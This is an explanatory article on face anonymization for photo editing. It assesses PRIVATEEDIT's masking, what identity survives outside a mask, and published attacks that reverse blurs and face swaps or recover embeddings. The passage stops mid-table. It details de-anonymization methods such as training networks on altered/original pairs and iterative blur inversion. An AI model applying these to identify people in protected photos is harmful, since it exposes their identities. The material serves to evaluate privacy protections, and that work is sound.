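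Tamboli and colleagues prefer masking to blurring or adding noise because, they say, a mask deletes the face instead of degrading it and leaves the editor a clear gap to fill. They also argue that stored copies of masked pictures are less useful for resale or making deepfakes. In Purdue University's *Privacy by design* (2026), which announces a patent application for the system, co-author Vaneet Aggarwal lists "Full privacy" as its first benefit. Tamboli and colleagues' paper supports this claim with a proof that the masked input holds no information about identity, but the proof assumes that identity lies entirely within the covered region.

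Much of the case for masking holds whether the invented face scores 0.12 or 0.30 on the reconstruction test. If the program replaces every face pixel with a constant before upload, the company can't store, sell or train on those pixels. Someone who would otherwise have uploaded the whole photograph reveals much less.

The improvement in likeness is also well supported. People who use PRIVATEEDIT get their own face back instead of the slightly different one the service would have given them. Ilyosbekov found a similar benefit with newer editors by pasting only the edited jaw or nose into the original photograph. This cut the median colour change in the part of the face that should have stayed the same from 3.14 to 0.04 on a standard scale. Keeping the original pixels is therefore worthwhile even for people who don't mind uploading their face.

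The protection depends on finding the face. Ilyosbekov reports that MediaPipe detects no face in a true profile view, and Tamboli and colleagues tested only people looking towards the camera. A program for everyday use would have to refuse to upload a picture when it finds no face, because uploading it could expose the whole face without the user noticing.

When Tamboli and colleagues asked one OpenAI editor to make headshots from masked photographs, without asking it to identify or restore the person, the faces it drew had low average similarity to the hidden ones. This offers some reassurance to people who put masked photographs through ordinary edits, since the invented face will usually be a poor likeness. But it provides little evidence about whether a company or stranger trying to identify someone could do so from the hair, ears, clothes and background that the mask leaves visible.

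## What identity information survives outside the mask?

The privacy case for PRIVATEEDIT includes a short proof about the picture that leaves the user's device. Tamboli and colleagues take the face embedding z that a recogniser would compute from the original photograph, and state that the masked picture I_m holds no information about it:

I(z; I_m) = 0

The equation explicitly assumes that identity lies entirely within the covered region. Under that assumption, someone who has only the masked picture can do no better than guess from the surroundings.

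Suppose a photograph with the whole face masked shows one of eight colleagues, all equally likely. Identifying the person takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions that each halve the group. If four of the colleagues have dark hair and the picture shows dark hair, four candidates remain, so the picture has supplied 1 bit and 2 are still missing. The mutual information between the masked picture and the person's identity would be zero only if every masked picture left all eight people equally likely.

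Hair can also provide information about features under the mask. Suppose three of the four dark-haired colleagues have brown eyes, but only one of the four fair-haired ones does. Before anyone sees the picture, the chance of brown eyes is 50%. Seeing dark hair raises it to 75%, which provides about 0.19 bits of information about the hidden iris. So the equation holds only if the mask covers the feature and everything outside the mask is unrelated to the face. In real people, hair, skin, age and gender are correlated with the face.

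Tamboli and colleagues themselves supply the counterexample by granting that hair, clothing and body shape reveal some traits, including gender. A face embedding also contains information about gender, which is a good reason to pair strangers of the same gender when setting a threshold, as Cooper and Farid did. So if the picture reveals gender, the quantity in the equation must be above zero, by the data-processing inequality.

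Gender alone reveals little about identity. If half the people are women and a model identifies gender correctly 84% of the time, its answers provide at least 0.37 bits of the roughly 20 needed to single out one person in a million. The rest of the picture may or may not provide the other 19.6 bits.

The proof establishes that a constant fill passes on no information found only in the covered pixels. Tamboli and colleagues exclude "unique contextual identifiers" from this guarantee in their list of limits, and elsewhere they exclude readable documents, landmarks, tattoos and birthmarks.

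### What chatbots could tell from a covered face

To measure the leak, Tamboli and colleagues asked Gemini, Grok and LLaMA (Meta's family of downloadable models) to name seven traits of the people in the original and masked photographs, including age group, gender, eye colour and facial hair. They report most results as F1-scores. With TP for correct "yes" answers, FP for wrong "yes" answers and FN for cases the model missed, the score is

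F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and runs from 0 to 1. Covering the inner face cut the models' average F1 from 0.88 to 0.36 for moustaches and from 0.87 to 0.50 for beards. Under the full mask it was 0.21 for brown eyes. Gender hardly changed and still scored 0.84, which Tamboli and colleagues put down to hairstyle, jawline and clothing. Age fell only moderately, probably because grey hair and the shape of the head remain visible.

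Tamboli and colleagues say that performance on facial traits collapses to nearly random, but the F1 score from random guessing depends on how common a trait is. A model that answers "yes" for everyone scores about 0.10 if 5 people in 100 have a moustache and 0.33 if 20 do. An F1 of 0.36 would be well above guessing in the first case and close to it in the second, and the paper doesn't report how many of its 100 celebrities had moustaches. If only a handful did, one or two lucky answers would also change the score a lot.

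Average accuracy on brown eyes fell from 0.91 to 0.05, which Tamboli and colleagues take to mean that the models could no longer see the iris. But random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, and reversing answers that are wrong 95% of the time would make them 95% accurate. If half the people had brown eyes, answers that are 5% accurate would contain about 0.71 bits of information about eye colour, compared with 0.56 bits for answers that are 91% accurate.

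A mask doesn't make eye colour easier to read, so the 5% must measure something else. A model that always answered "no" would score 5% if 95 of the 100 people had brown eyes, but its F1 would be 0. More likely, the models often replied that they couldn't tell, and the scoring counted those replies as wrong.

The two published figures are also inconsistent. With 95 wrong answers in 100, at most 5 can be correct "yes" answers, so F1 can't exceed 10/105, or about 0.10. The reported F1 is 0.21, and averaging over three models doesn't raise the limit. Either the two figures come from different runs, or one of them excludes replies where a model declined to answer.

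A better test would require the models to choose an answer and compare their accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. Until someone runs it, the drop from 0.91 to 0.05 shows only that the models stopped giving correct answers, not how much they could have inferred.

### Recognising people without their faces

*Person re-identification*, a branch of computer vision, identifies people without relying on their faces. It matches pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras, mainly by clothing, build and hair.

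In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) hid the faces in five standard collections of person re-identification images. One of them, Market1501, contains images of 1,501 people recorded by six cameras outside a campus supermarket. On this collection, the best of their six models ranked the right person first in 95.5% of searches with faces visible and in 94.6% after they had blacked out every detected face pixel. They welcomed the result because it means researchers can hide faces in public collections and still use them. It also means that a black box over the face may not keep someone anonymous.

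*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) includes a test on people whose faces were clearly visible, and the model that used the whole body still beat the one that used only the face. Small, blurry faces therefore don't fully explain the whole-body model's advantage.

Covering the whole person makes recognition much harder. In *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization Using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zwick, Klemp and colleagues (2024) tested a different recogniser on Market1501. Masking people from head to foot cut its success rate from 94.4% to 12.7%. In the examples they show, the recogniser matched people with similarly coloured clothes. The remaining 12.7% presumably came from the background and the outline of the body.

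The supermarket pictures are an easier test, because each person wears the same outfit throughout. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested a harder and more familiar case with photographs from Flickr. The system was trained on roughly ten labelled pictures of each of about 600 people, then had to name them in other pictures using the body and the scene. With every head blacked out, it was right 71.3% of the time when both sets of pictures came from the same event, and 23.9% of the time, about 12 times better than chance, when they came from different days and the clothes had changed. With heads visible, the figures were 86.4% and 51.1%.

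Most of the identifying information that remains when a person's head is covered is tied to the occasion, so a new outfit on another day removes much of it, but not all. The system Oh and colleagues tested is ten years old and used only the pixels. They call their results a lower bound because a photo's timestamp, location and camera identifier could also help identify someone.

*Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence. It studies *customised diffusion models*, which are generators trained further on a few photographs of one person. The researchers add faint noise to the photographs to spoil this training. To check what the noise failed to remove, they masked the faces in the generated pictures and used CLIP to compare the rest with real photographs of the person. The similarity was 0.43 with noise aimed at the face, 0.40 with noise aimed at the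 whole picture and 0.38 with both. They conclude that hair, the outline of the head, pose, clothing, lighting and scene all help to identify a person. They may well be right, but CLIP responds to everything in a picture, and they give no score for photographs of two different people, which might also reach 0.38.

Clothes identify someone only if few others in the group wear them. *StablePrivacy* (2026) makes this point about a video tool that replaces people but keeps the type and colour of their clothing. A dark coat reveals almost nothing about who is wearing it in a crowd of commuters in dark coats. An unusual haircut or a company uniform in a portrait uploaded to a retouching service can rule out many more people.

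The surroundings can also be used to find the original photograph. Barattin, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization*, call it a "glaring privacy vulnerability" when an anonymized picture keeps the original background, clothes or hair, because anyone can compare these with the original. PRIVATEEDIT keeps all three in the picture it uploads. If the same portrait is already on a public profile, the company could identify the person by finding the matching photograph, without recognising the face. The hundred celebrity pictures in Tamboli and colleagues' test come from a public collection, so anyone who has it could identify them all this way.

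Even a photograph of an empty room can reveal a good deal about where someone lives. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 picked the right metropolitan area for 99% of a set of users' photographs, with a median error of about 5.5 km. With web search and the ability to zoom in, its median error on pictures of people at private homes was about 1.1 km. A location doesn't identify someone by itself, but it leaves far fewer candidates when combined with an age group and a hairstyle.

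### Missed faces

All of this assumes that the mask covers what it should, but software can only cover a face that it finds. When Dietlmeier and colleagues checked by eye, they found that their detector had missed about 2% of faces in one collection and about 10% in three others. In the oldest and blurriest collection, it found a face in only 5.7% of the pictures from one camera, partly because many people had turned away. They then made the detector far less strict and, where it still found nothing, blurred the spot where a face usually was.

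Tamboli and colleagues suggest extending PRIVATEEDIT to team photos and family portraits by masking each detected face in turn. At a miss rate of 10%, a picture of ten people would have about a 65% chance of showing at least one uncovered face. Faces are much easier to detect in a posed group photo than in surveillance footage, so the actual miss rate should be lower, but the chance of missing at least one face still rises with each person in the photo.

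It makes sense to err on the side of masking too much. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) had to distinguish museum visitors from the people in the paintings. Their program asks a multimodal model whether each figure is a real person, a painted one, a shadow or uncertain, and also masks the uncertain ones. They reason that missing a person reveals an identity, whereas an extra mask removes only a bit of background. They also enlarge every mask slightly.

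### Tight outlines

A mask over the central features leaves much of the face's identity in place. In *StyleID*, Le and Carlsson (2022) replaced parts of the face in 30,000 celebrity portraits with the same parts of a randomly generated face and measured how far the embedding moved. The average distance was 0.28 after replacing the eyes, 0.72 after replacing the eyes and nose, and 0.79 after replacing the eyes, nose and mouth, all below the 0.9 and 1.25 they cite as thresholds for telling people apart with ArcFace.

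An average portrait with someone else's eyes, nose and mouth would still have passed as the original person. If the embeddings have length 1, a distance of 0.79 equals a cosine similarity of about 0.69, close to the 0.71 that Cooper and Farid found for two real photographs of one person. The comparison is a little unfair because the rest of the portrait, including its lighting and pose, stayed the same. But the cheeks, jaw and forehead clearly matter to the recogniser, so a mask has to cover more than the eyes, nose and mouth to hide someone's identity.

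PRIVATEEDIT's mask covers the cheeks, but its shape causes a smaller problem, because the program draws the outline around points on the person's face. Anyone who receives the picture can see where the constant colour begins and estimate roughly how wide and long the inner face is, even though Tamboli and colleagues write that the mask never leaves the device and assume the attacker doesn't have it. Two people with identical hair and clothes would therefore produce different masked pictures. A plain oval of fixed proportions, large enough for any face, would hide the face's dimensions.

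Chen and colleagues replaced each person in their videos with an invented one of a different age, build and outfit, but kept the outline of the moving body so that the action stayed the same. Software that recognises people by their walk still matched 42.6% of them. A still portrait shows no walk, and an oval reveals far less than a moving silhouette, but in both cases the boundary of the mask carries information about the person behind it.

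### Soft edges and traced lines

The proof covers only a solid fill. It may not apply if the program softly blends an edge overlay onto the face, as the paper's method section describes.

A soft mask edge is a problem because its blended pixels still contain some of the original. Suppose that near the border the program mixes 90% black with 10% of the photograph. A pixel with the value 200 becomes 20, which looks black. Someone who knows the mixture can multiply by ten and recover the 200, to within about 5 levels because of rounding. Tamboli and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so keeping the mixture secret wouldn't be a defence. A mask prevents this kind of recovery only where it replaces the pixels completely.

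The edge overlay matters more because it could reach the middle of the face, where an image generator could use lines traced from the original features as a guide. Zwick and colleagues mention ControlNet, an add-on for diffusion models that can make a new picture follow a given set of edges. The resulting face could have the right proportions even though the model generated all of the skin.

If the lines come only from the border of the mask, they add nothing to what the outline already shows. This is easy to test by running two photographs that differ only inside the mask through the program and comparing the resulting files. If the mask is filled with a constant, the files must be identical. Tamboli and colleagues don't report such a check. It would also establish what the editor received as input when it generated faces that scored 0.12 against the originals.

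### A larger mask or a better edit

Tamboli and colleagues let users choose how much of the face to cover and tested four settings. The table gives F1-scores for guessing five traits from the masked picture, so lower scores mean more privacy. The last two columns describe the finished picture, after the program has put the real face back.

| Share of the face covered | Moustache | Beard | Brown eyes | Age group | Gender | Cosine similarity to the original | CLIP score |
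|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

These figures favour full coverage when privacy matters. Raising coverage from 60% to 100% lowers likeness by 0.06 and the picture's fit to the instruction by 0.02, and it makes the models much worse at guessing eye colour and moustaches. The gender score barely changes, as one would expect if the models infer gender from hair and clothes. The beard score rises slightly at the last step, probably because of noise, and the other columns may contain a similar amount.

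The table's cosine similarities describe only the finished pictures, though, so they can't show whether a company that received an image with a 60% mask could recognise the person. Tamboli and colleagues also don't say which part of the face the smaller masks leave uncovered. This matters because, in Le and Carlsson's measurements, replacing both the nose and the eyes moved the embedding more than twice as far as replacing the eyes alone.

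The table also stops at 100%, so it doesn't cover masks that include the hair, ears and neck, where much of the remaining information is. Larger masks have drawbacks, though. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025) point out in *NullFace* that erasing a face also erases its gaze, expression and head angle, and an editor that invents new ones may return a head that the real face no longer fits. In an extreme case, Zwick and colleagues masked out every person in a set of street scenes and trained a model on them to outline pedestrians. On ordinary pictures, the overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 0.836 to 0.006.

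How much a user loses depends on the edit. Kung and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who wants to publish a picture of a treated cheek, which has to stay visible while the rest of the face changes. A professional headshot is easier, because the editor will replace the clothes and background anyway. The program could cover those before upload too, and the finished picture might suffer very little, although Tamboli and colleagues didn't try it. Hair is harder to hide because people want their own hair in their headshot. To keep it from the company, the program would have to cut it out on the device before the new background exists, then fit it to that background strand by strand.

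## Why can some blurred or replaced faces be reversed?

A blur depends on the face underneath it, as does the output of many replacement methods, but a solid fill does not. A specialist can therefore often reverse the alteration by training a model on pairs of altered and original faces.

Strong blur removes fine detail such as eyelashes and wrinkles, but recognition software can also use colouring and rough proportions. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) described networks that learned from faces blurred with YouTube's tool. Given a blurred face and 40 possible people, they identified the right person more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for a random guess. In 2020, Dietlmeier and colleagues still thought that strong blur was safe. They argued that it removes all fine detail, that sharpening software only invents a plausible face, and that Google had blurred faces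 in Street View since 2009 without any major incident.

### What blur leaves in the picture

Suppose a blur replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with 60% of its own value and 40% of the other's. Pixels of 200 and 100 become 160 and 140. Their total is still 300, but their difference has shrunk from 100 to 20. Someone who knows the percentages can multiply the difference by five, then use it with the total to recover both pixels exactly.

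A stronger blur might use 51% and 49%, which gives 151 and 149. The difference is 2, so it has to be multiplied by 50 to recover the original. Image files store whole numbers, so rounding can change each blurred value by up to half a level and the difference by up to one. The original difference could then be anything from 50 to 150. Pixelation replaces both pixels with 150, which removes the difference.

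A heavily blurred image could match a range of faces, but a model that has learned what faces look like can rule out most of them.

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, put the comparison in general terms. Let A stand for all the photographs that could show Anna, B for all those that could show Berta, and D for a measure of how different the two collections are:

D(blur(A), blur(B)) = D(A, B)

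D(pixelate(A), pixelate(B)) ≤ D(A, B)

D(fill(A), fill(B)) = 0

At full numerical precision, different pictures always have different blurred versions, so the two women stay as easy to tell apart as before. Covering both faces with the same fill makes them identical. Pixelation hides more than a blur but less than a fill, and how much it hides depends on the faces.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also reversed real blurring software without any training pairs. Their program starts from random noise, blurs this guess with the same software, compares the result with the published picture, and adjusts the guess. It repeats this 5,000 times to solve

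x* = argmin_x ‖y − G(x)‖

where y is the published picture and G is the blurring program. The attacker has to know the software and its settings, including how it rounds. To avoid identifying real people, the researchers measured success on digits and licence plates instead of faces. A plate-reading program got 35% of the characters right on lightly blurred plates and 88% after the reversal. With a somewhat stronger blur, the figures were 26% and 60%. The program scored about 22% even on plates reduced to one flat colour, so that is the floor.

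The reversal had no effect on pixelated plates. Pixelating an already pixelated picture leaves it unchanged, so the pixelated plate solves the equation exactly, as do countless other pictures.

A classifier trained on pixelated pictures did much better. It correctly identified 83.5% of handwritten digits that Mahloujifar and colleagues had reduced to 16 squares, and 55.1% of house numbers treated the same way. An ordinary classifier identified only about a quarter in each case, with or without the reversal. Choosing among ten digits is far easier than choosing among thousands of faces, but the result shows that a classifier trained on altered pictures can extract information that solving the equation can't.

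### Training a model to undo a heavy blur

Zhai and colleagues built an attack on blurred faces called Revelio. They started with 28,000 celebrity portraits of 6,084 people, each 256 pixels on a side, and blurred every one. They then trained a diffusion model to predict the noise in a clear portrait while it also saw the blurred version b:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, b, t)‖² ]

The training is nearly the same as for inpainting, except that the blurred face guides Revelio over the whole picture at every step.

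The results vary from run to run, especially under heavy blur. Some runs give a close likeness and others a quite different face. Zhai and colleagues expected the best runs to be those in which the model reproduced features it had memorised from the person's other photographs. They therefore restored each blurred face 50 times, matched each restoration to the person in the collection with the closest photograph, and chose the most frequent match.

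Once the attack has named a person, it retrieves photographs of that person and trains the model a little more on them, changing only the attention layers, which relate distant parts of the picture to one another. This improves the likeness but doesn't make the name more accurate, because the attack has already chosen it.

The test used 97 photographs of 50 people. The table shows how often each method identified the right person. The light blur averaged over a square of 37 by 37 pixels, and the heavy blur over 81 by 81 pixels.

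| Method | Light blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the blurred face directly | 38.1% | 0% |
| PULSE, a general restoration tool | 0% | 0% |
| GFP-GAN, a general restoration tool | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| DifFace, a general restoration tool | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Fantômas, retrained on each blur | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| Recogniser retrained on blurred faces | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

Revelio correctly identified 93 of the 97 heavily blurred faces, even though recognition software couldn't match any of them directly. According to Zhai and colleagues, its errors involved people who looked alike or wore similar makeup. With so few test pictures, the true rate could be from about 90% to 98%.

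All 50 people had other photographs in the collection of 28,000. Those photographs were used to train the model and as the gallery it searched, but the test photographs were in neither. The 95.9% is therefore a closed-set result and doesn't measure how often Revelio would name someone whose photographs the attacker lacks.

### People missing from the collection

Zhai and colleagues ran a separate test of Revelio on 97 photographs of 91 people it had never seen. Revelio can't name such people, so the researchers checked whether it could detect that they were new to it and whether it could still draw their faces.

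The program reports that a person isn't in the collection if even the best match among the 50 restorations is too distant. At the best setting, it detected 92% of the people who were absent and wrongly rejected 12% of those who were present.

The restored faces were less accurate for strangers, but not by much. Zhai and colleagues measured the angle between the ArcFace embeddings of each restored face and its original. If the angles are in radians, as their values suggest, they convert to the following cosine similarities for the heavy blur:

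| Picture compared with the original | Angle | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred face, unrestored | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| Restored by DifFace | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Restored by Fantômas | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| Revelio, person missing and correctly detected | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Revelio, person in the collection | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Revelio, person in the collection, after extra training | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.65 for someone who wasn't in the model's training data is strong evidence that the blurred picture retains identifying information, since the model can't have memorised that person. The model may also have used features of similar-looking people in its training set, as Zhai and colleagues suggest, but it would still have needed the blurred picture to determine which features to use.

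These scores probably overstate likeness, because they compare each restored face with the same photograph that the researchers blurred. A second photograph of each person would have made a harder test and shown whether a stranger's restored face could be used to find that person in another gallery.

The attacker doesn't need to know how strong the blur is. Zhai and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the size of the square from the blurred picture, and its average error was less than one pixel. Revelio still gave good results when the estimate was off by as much as six pixels.

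### Recognising the blur without drawing a face

The retrained recogniser in the table is a version of ArcFace that uses "parrot recognition", so it identifies people without reconstructing their faces. It correctly identified 51.5% of heavily blurred faces, while a network trained only on clear faces identified none.

Zhai and colleagues took this method from *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023). Hanisch and colleagues, like Todt and colleagues, object to testing anonymization with a recogniser that has seen only clear faces. Their example is a program that cuts every face into blocks and always shuffles them in the same way. A standard recogniser fails on the shuffled faces, so the program seems to anonymize very well, but anyone who works out the order can put the blocks back.

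They recommend training recognisers on altered pictures and trying more than one network, because the network that works best on clear faces may not work best on altered ones. They also recommend testing on a small group of easily distinguished people. Large groups make recognition harder, which makes anonymization look better than it is.

Revelio outperforms the retrained recogniser, but by the data-processing inequality, reconstructing a face can't add information about who it is, except through what the model retained about the person from training. Both methods learned from blurred pictures, so the recogniser's 51.5% probably reflects how well that network learned rather than how much identifying information the blurred pictures contain. Revelio also makes 50 attempts per picture and takes a vote to smooth out its errors.

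### Which methods can be reversed

Todt and colleagues tested one general attack on 15 methods of altering faces. For each method, they trained a fairly simple network on pairs of altered and original portraits of 4,500 celebrities. They then used the network to reconstruct altered pictures of 300 other celebrities and checked whether recognition software could identify the people in the reconstructions. Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible.

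They distinguish two ways a network can recover a face, inversion and reconstruction. In inversion, it undoes the operation itself, which is how it reversed block shuffling almost perfectly. In reconstruction, it fills in missing parts from what it has learned about faces, for example by inferring the colour of one eye from the other.

The four methods that best resisted reconstruction all overwrite the face. DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN replace it with a generated face, and the other two average it with similar faces of other people. After the attack, recognition software identified the right person in at most 15% of cases for each method. With DeepPrivacy, any identifying information that remains presumably comes from the face's surroundings.

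A formal privacy guarantee didn't always prevent reconstruction. DP Snow turns a fixed share of pixels grey, but its guarantee applies only to two pictures that differ in a single pixel, so it doesn't cover pictures of different people. Todt and colleagues' network restored the faces almost perfectly from the remaining pixels.

Todt and colleagues trained their network on computer-generated faces instead of real photographs, and the attack still worked on real celebrities for most methods of altering faces. Networks did worse when the blur in their training pictures differed in strength from the blur in the test pictures, and worse still as the training pictures became less like the test pictures.

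A method that resists this attack isn't necessarily safe. When Zhai and colleagues retrained the same network on the heavy blur, it identified only 8% of the faces, compared with 95.9% for Revelio. Todt and colleagues kept their network simple to learn why reversal works, so their results show the least that a better-equipped attacker could do.

### Faces replaced by a model that saw the original

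Rosberg and colleagues aimed their attack at replacement methods that work from the real face. For each method, they trained a network to minimise

L = 5 · L_identity + 5 · L_pixel + L_perceptual

L_identity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. L_pixel is the average difference between pixel values, and L_perceptual compares how an image-recognition network responds to the recovered face and to the original.

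They then measured how often five recognition networks matched the recovered faces to the right people in a collection of video frames. The table gives the average over the five networks at three false match rates.

| Replacement method | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 88% | 79% |
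| FIVA | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 5% | 2% |

HYDRO is Rosberg and colleagues' own method. The rates may be somewhat too favorable to the attacker, because the researchers took ten frames from each video, and frames from one video share lighting and background. That can't explain the gap between HYDRO and the other methods, since the researchers tested them all the same way.

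Comparing two versions of HYDRO helps explain why it resists the attack. Without its last stage, HYDRO is an ordinary replacement method, and the attack matched 97% of faces at the loosest setting. The last stage adds a little random noise to the new face and uses a diffusion model to clean up the picture. This cut the rate to 8%, even though the attack network had trained on pictures that had been through this stage and could have learned a way around it. The traces of the original face were evidently so faint that a little noise hid most of them. The network can learn to undo a fixed shuffle or blur, but it can't learn to subtract random noise that is different each time.

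Cleaning a noisy picture may restore a little information about the person's identity. At one low noise level, the attack matched 4% of faces when the researchers left the noise in, and 14% after the diffusion model had cleaned the pictures. One possible reason is that the noisy pictures were harder for the attack network to use. Another is that HYDRO steers the cleaning with the real person's embedding multiplied by −1. This changes the sign of every number in the embedding but doesn't hide any of them, so the cleaned picture can still depend on who the person was.

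### From the protected picture straight to the embedding

An attacker who wants a name can skip the picture and recover the embedding. Guo and colleagues do this in FaceLinkGen with two copies of the same ArcFace network. One copy, t, stays fixed and reads the original photograph. The other, s, reads the protected version P(x), and training adjusts it until the two embeddings agree:

L = 1 − cos( s(P(x)), t(x) )

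After that, s turns a protected picture of someone new into an ordinary embedding, which the attacker can compare with embeddings of ordinary photographs.

Guo and colleagues tried this on four tools that change a photograph so that friends still recognise the person but software doesn't. TIP-IM and Protego add small disturbances, WDP uses a diffusion model, and PerceptFace creates a new identity that looks much the same to people. For these tools, they trained s on two photographs of each person, as described earlier. They then searched for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 images, with either the search picture or the gallery picture protected. The table shows how often the right person was the top match.

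| Protection | Standard recogniser | After a network that redraws the face | FaceLinkGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 54.2% | 88.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 25.5% | 82.3% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 3.1% | 48.4% |

All four tools would look excellent if judged by the first column. The redrawing network reverses TIP-IM better than FaceLinkGen does, but it barely reverses WDP.

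PerceptFace gives all of a user's protected pictures the same invented identity, so an attacker could link them before any training. When both the search picture and the gallery picture were protected, a standard recogniser found the right person 91.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues compare the invented identity to a fixed pseudonym, which hides a name but lets anyone connect everything published under it.

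They also attacked three systems that let a server check someone's identity without seeing their face. Here they trained on 30,000 people and used a separate generator, Arc2Face, to draw a new portrait from each recovered embedding. One of the systems, DecoyFace, mixes in another person's face to mislead attackers. A redrawing network produced that decoy face, and the commercial service Face++ accepted only 1.4% of the network's pictures as the right person, compared with 81.0% of the portraits from FaceLinkGen.

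Those comparisons used the same photograph that the system had protected. When Guo and colleagues used a different photograph of the same person, Amazon's service accepted 41.9% of the DecoyFace portraits, down from 74.9%. It accepted 92.6% of the portraits generated from unprotected embeddings. The attack still worked on many people, but testing against the same photograph had overstated its success.

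An attack can also fail because the attacker didn't train the network well enough. Another of the three systems, MinusFace, resisted a redrawing network, according to its designers. When Guo and colleagues trained that network in the original way, Face++ accepted none of its pictures. After they changed the training algorithm and added a standard layer that rescales the signals inside the network, Face++ accepted 99.8%.

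### A recovery test without training pairs

Kung, Varanka and Sebe (2025), in *Reverse Personalization*, replace a face by running a diffusion model backwards. Their program first finds a sequence of noise from which the model would recreate the photograph exactly. It then generates the picture again from that noise while steering away from the person's embedding. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the embedding c and once without it, and the program combines the two predictions:

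ε̂ = ε(without c) + λ · [ ε(with c) − ε(without c) ]

A positive λ makes the face more like the person, so Kung and colleagues set λ to −10 to make it less like the person. The stored noise preserves the pose, expression and background.

*Reverse Personalization* tested whether its anonymization could be undone by applying negative guidance again to the finished pictures. The share of faces that software could re-identify fell slightly, from 0.77% to 0.57% for AdaFace on a collection of celebrity portraits and from 4.72% to 4.12% for another network on a collection of ordinary people. The researchers conclude that this approach can't restore the original identity.

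That conclusion is fair for this approach, but the approach is weak. Its second round pushes away from the embedding of the invented face. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, so there are a great many ways to move away from one face, and few of them lead to the original.

Kung and colleagues also argue that the outcome is hard to reverse because it depends on the model, the settings and how they interact. But they have published their code, so an attacker could use it to make training pairs, as Rosberg and colleagues did for six other methods. Until someone tries this on Reverse Personalization, its low re-identification rates are evidence of protection against standard software only.

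### What a general-purpose editor can do with a blurred face

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are not known to have been trained on pairs made with a particular anonymization tool. Neither the studies above nor Cooper and Farid tested them on blurred faces.

The closest comparison is with the three general restoration tools in Zhai and colleagues' table, which were trained to sharpen all kinds of damaged photographs. After these tools restored heavily blurred faces, software identified the right person in at most 1% of cases. Restoring lightly blurred faces did not improve matching either. Software matched 38.1% of the blurred pictures directly, 37.1% after DifFace and 26.8% after GFP-GAN. The restored faces looked much better, but some of the detail the tools invented evidently didn't match the real person.

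Even a specialist model can fail completely on pictures that differ from its training data. At the light setting, Revelio identified every face correctly, but it identified none after Zhai and colleagues saved the blurred pictures as compressed JPEG files. Adding random noise, or using a simpler blur that weights all the pixels in the square equally, also cut its success rate to zero. Turning the pictures upside down only cut it to 87.6%.

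An editor prompted to unblur a stranger's face is therefore likely to produce a convincing face that doesn't identify the person, much as it does with a solid fill. A lightly blurred face may be an exception, because the editor can copy colouring and proportions that are still visible.

A poor reconstruction from an editor would be weak evidence that the photograph is safe to publish, because the blurred file still depends on the hidden face and anyone who downloads it can attack it later with a better model. JPEG compression protected against Revelio only until Zhai and colleagues trained the model further on compressed pictures, after which it identified 88.7% of the faces.

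## What changes when the attacker already has other pictures of the person?

Revelio restored faces best when its training data already included other photographs of the same person. An attacker may well have such photographs, from a profile page, a staff directory or a customer's earlier uploads. A model given them can fill the masked area with a very good likeness. But the likeness then comes from those other photographs, so it is poor evidence of who is behind the mask.

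### Drawing a known face into the gap

Ding and colleagues built ReSem-Face, which reconstructs a masked face in three stages, using the masked image and five reference images of the same person.

A face recognition network turns each reference image into lists of numbers. The system compares these lists across the five photographs and averages them, which reduces the effect of anything specific to one picture, such as a smile or a shadow. Ding and colleagues call the result an identity bank.

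A second network combines the bank with the visible part of the masked input and predicts features of the missing region. One output describes shape and layout, and another describes skin and other appearance details. In training, the program compares these predictions with features of the real hidden region.

A diffusion model then draws the face. It consults the references and the predicted features through attention, a mechanism that lets a network look up the parts of one input that matter for another. In each attention block, the model adds up four results:

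Z_next = Self(Z) + Text(Z, Y) + Identity(Z, H) + Features(Z, S)

Z is the partly formed image inside the network, Y is the text prompt, H holds the identity information from the references, and S holds the predicted features. An ordinary inpainting model has only Z and Y. ReSem-Face also trains for 40 more steps on each new person, which takes about a minute on one graphics card.

Ding and colleagues tested ReSem-Face on people outside its training data, using celebrity portraits and VGGFace2, a more varied collection. They scored each completed face against the original with CosFace, a recognition network similar to ArcFace. The table compares ReSem-Face with an inpainting model that uses no references and with PVA, an earlier system that does. FID measures realism, and lower is better.

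| Method | References | Identity score, celebrities | FID, celebrities | Identity score, VGGFace2 | FID, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
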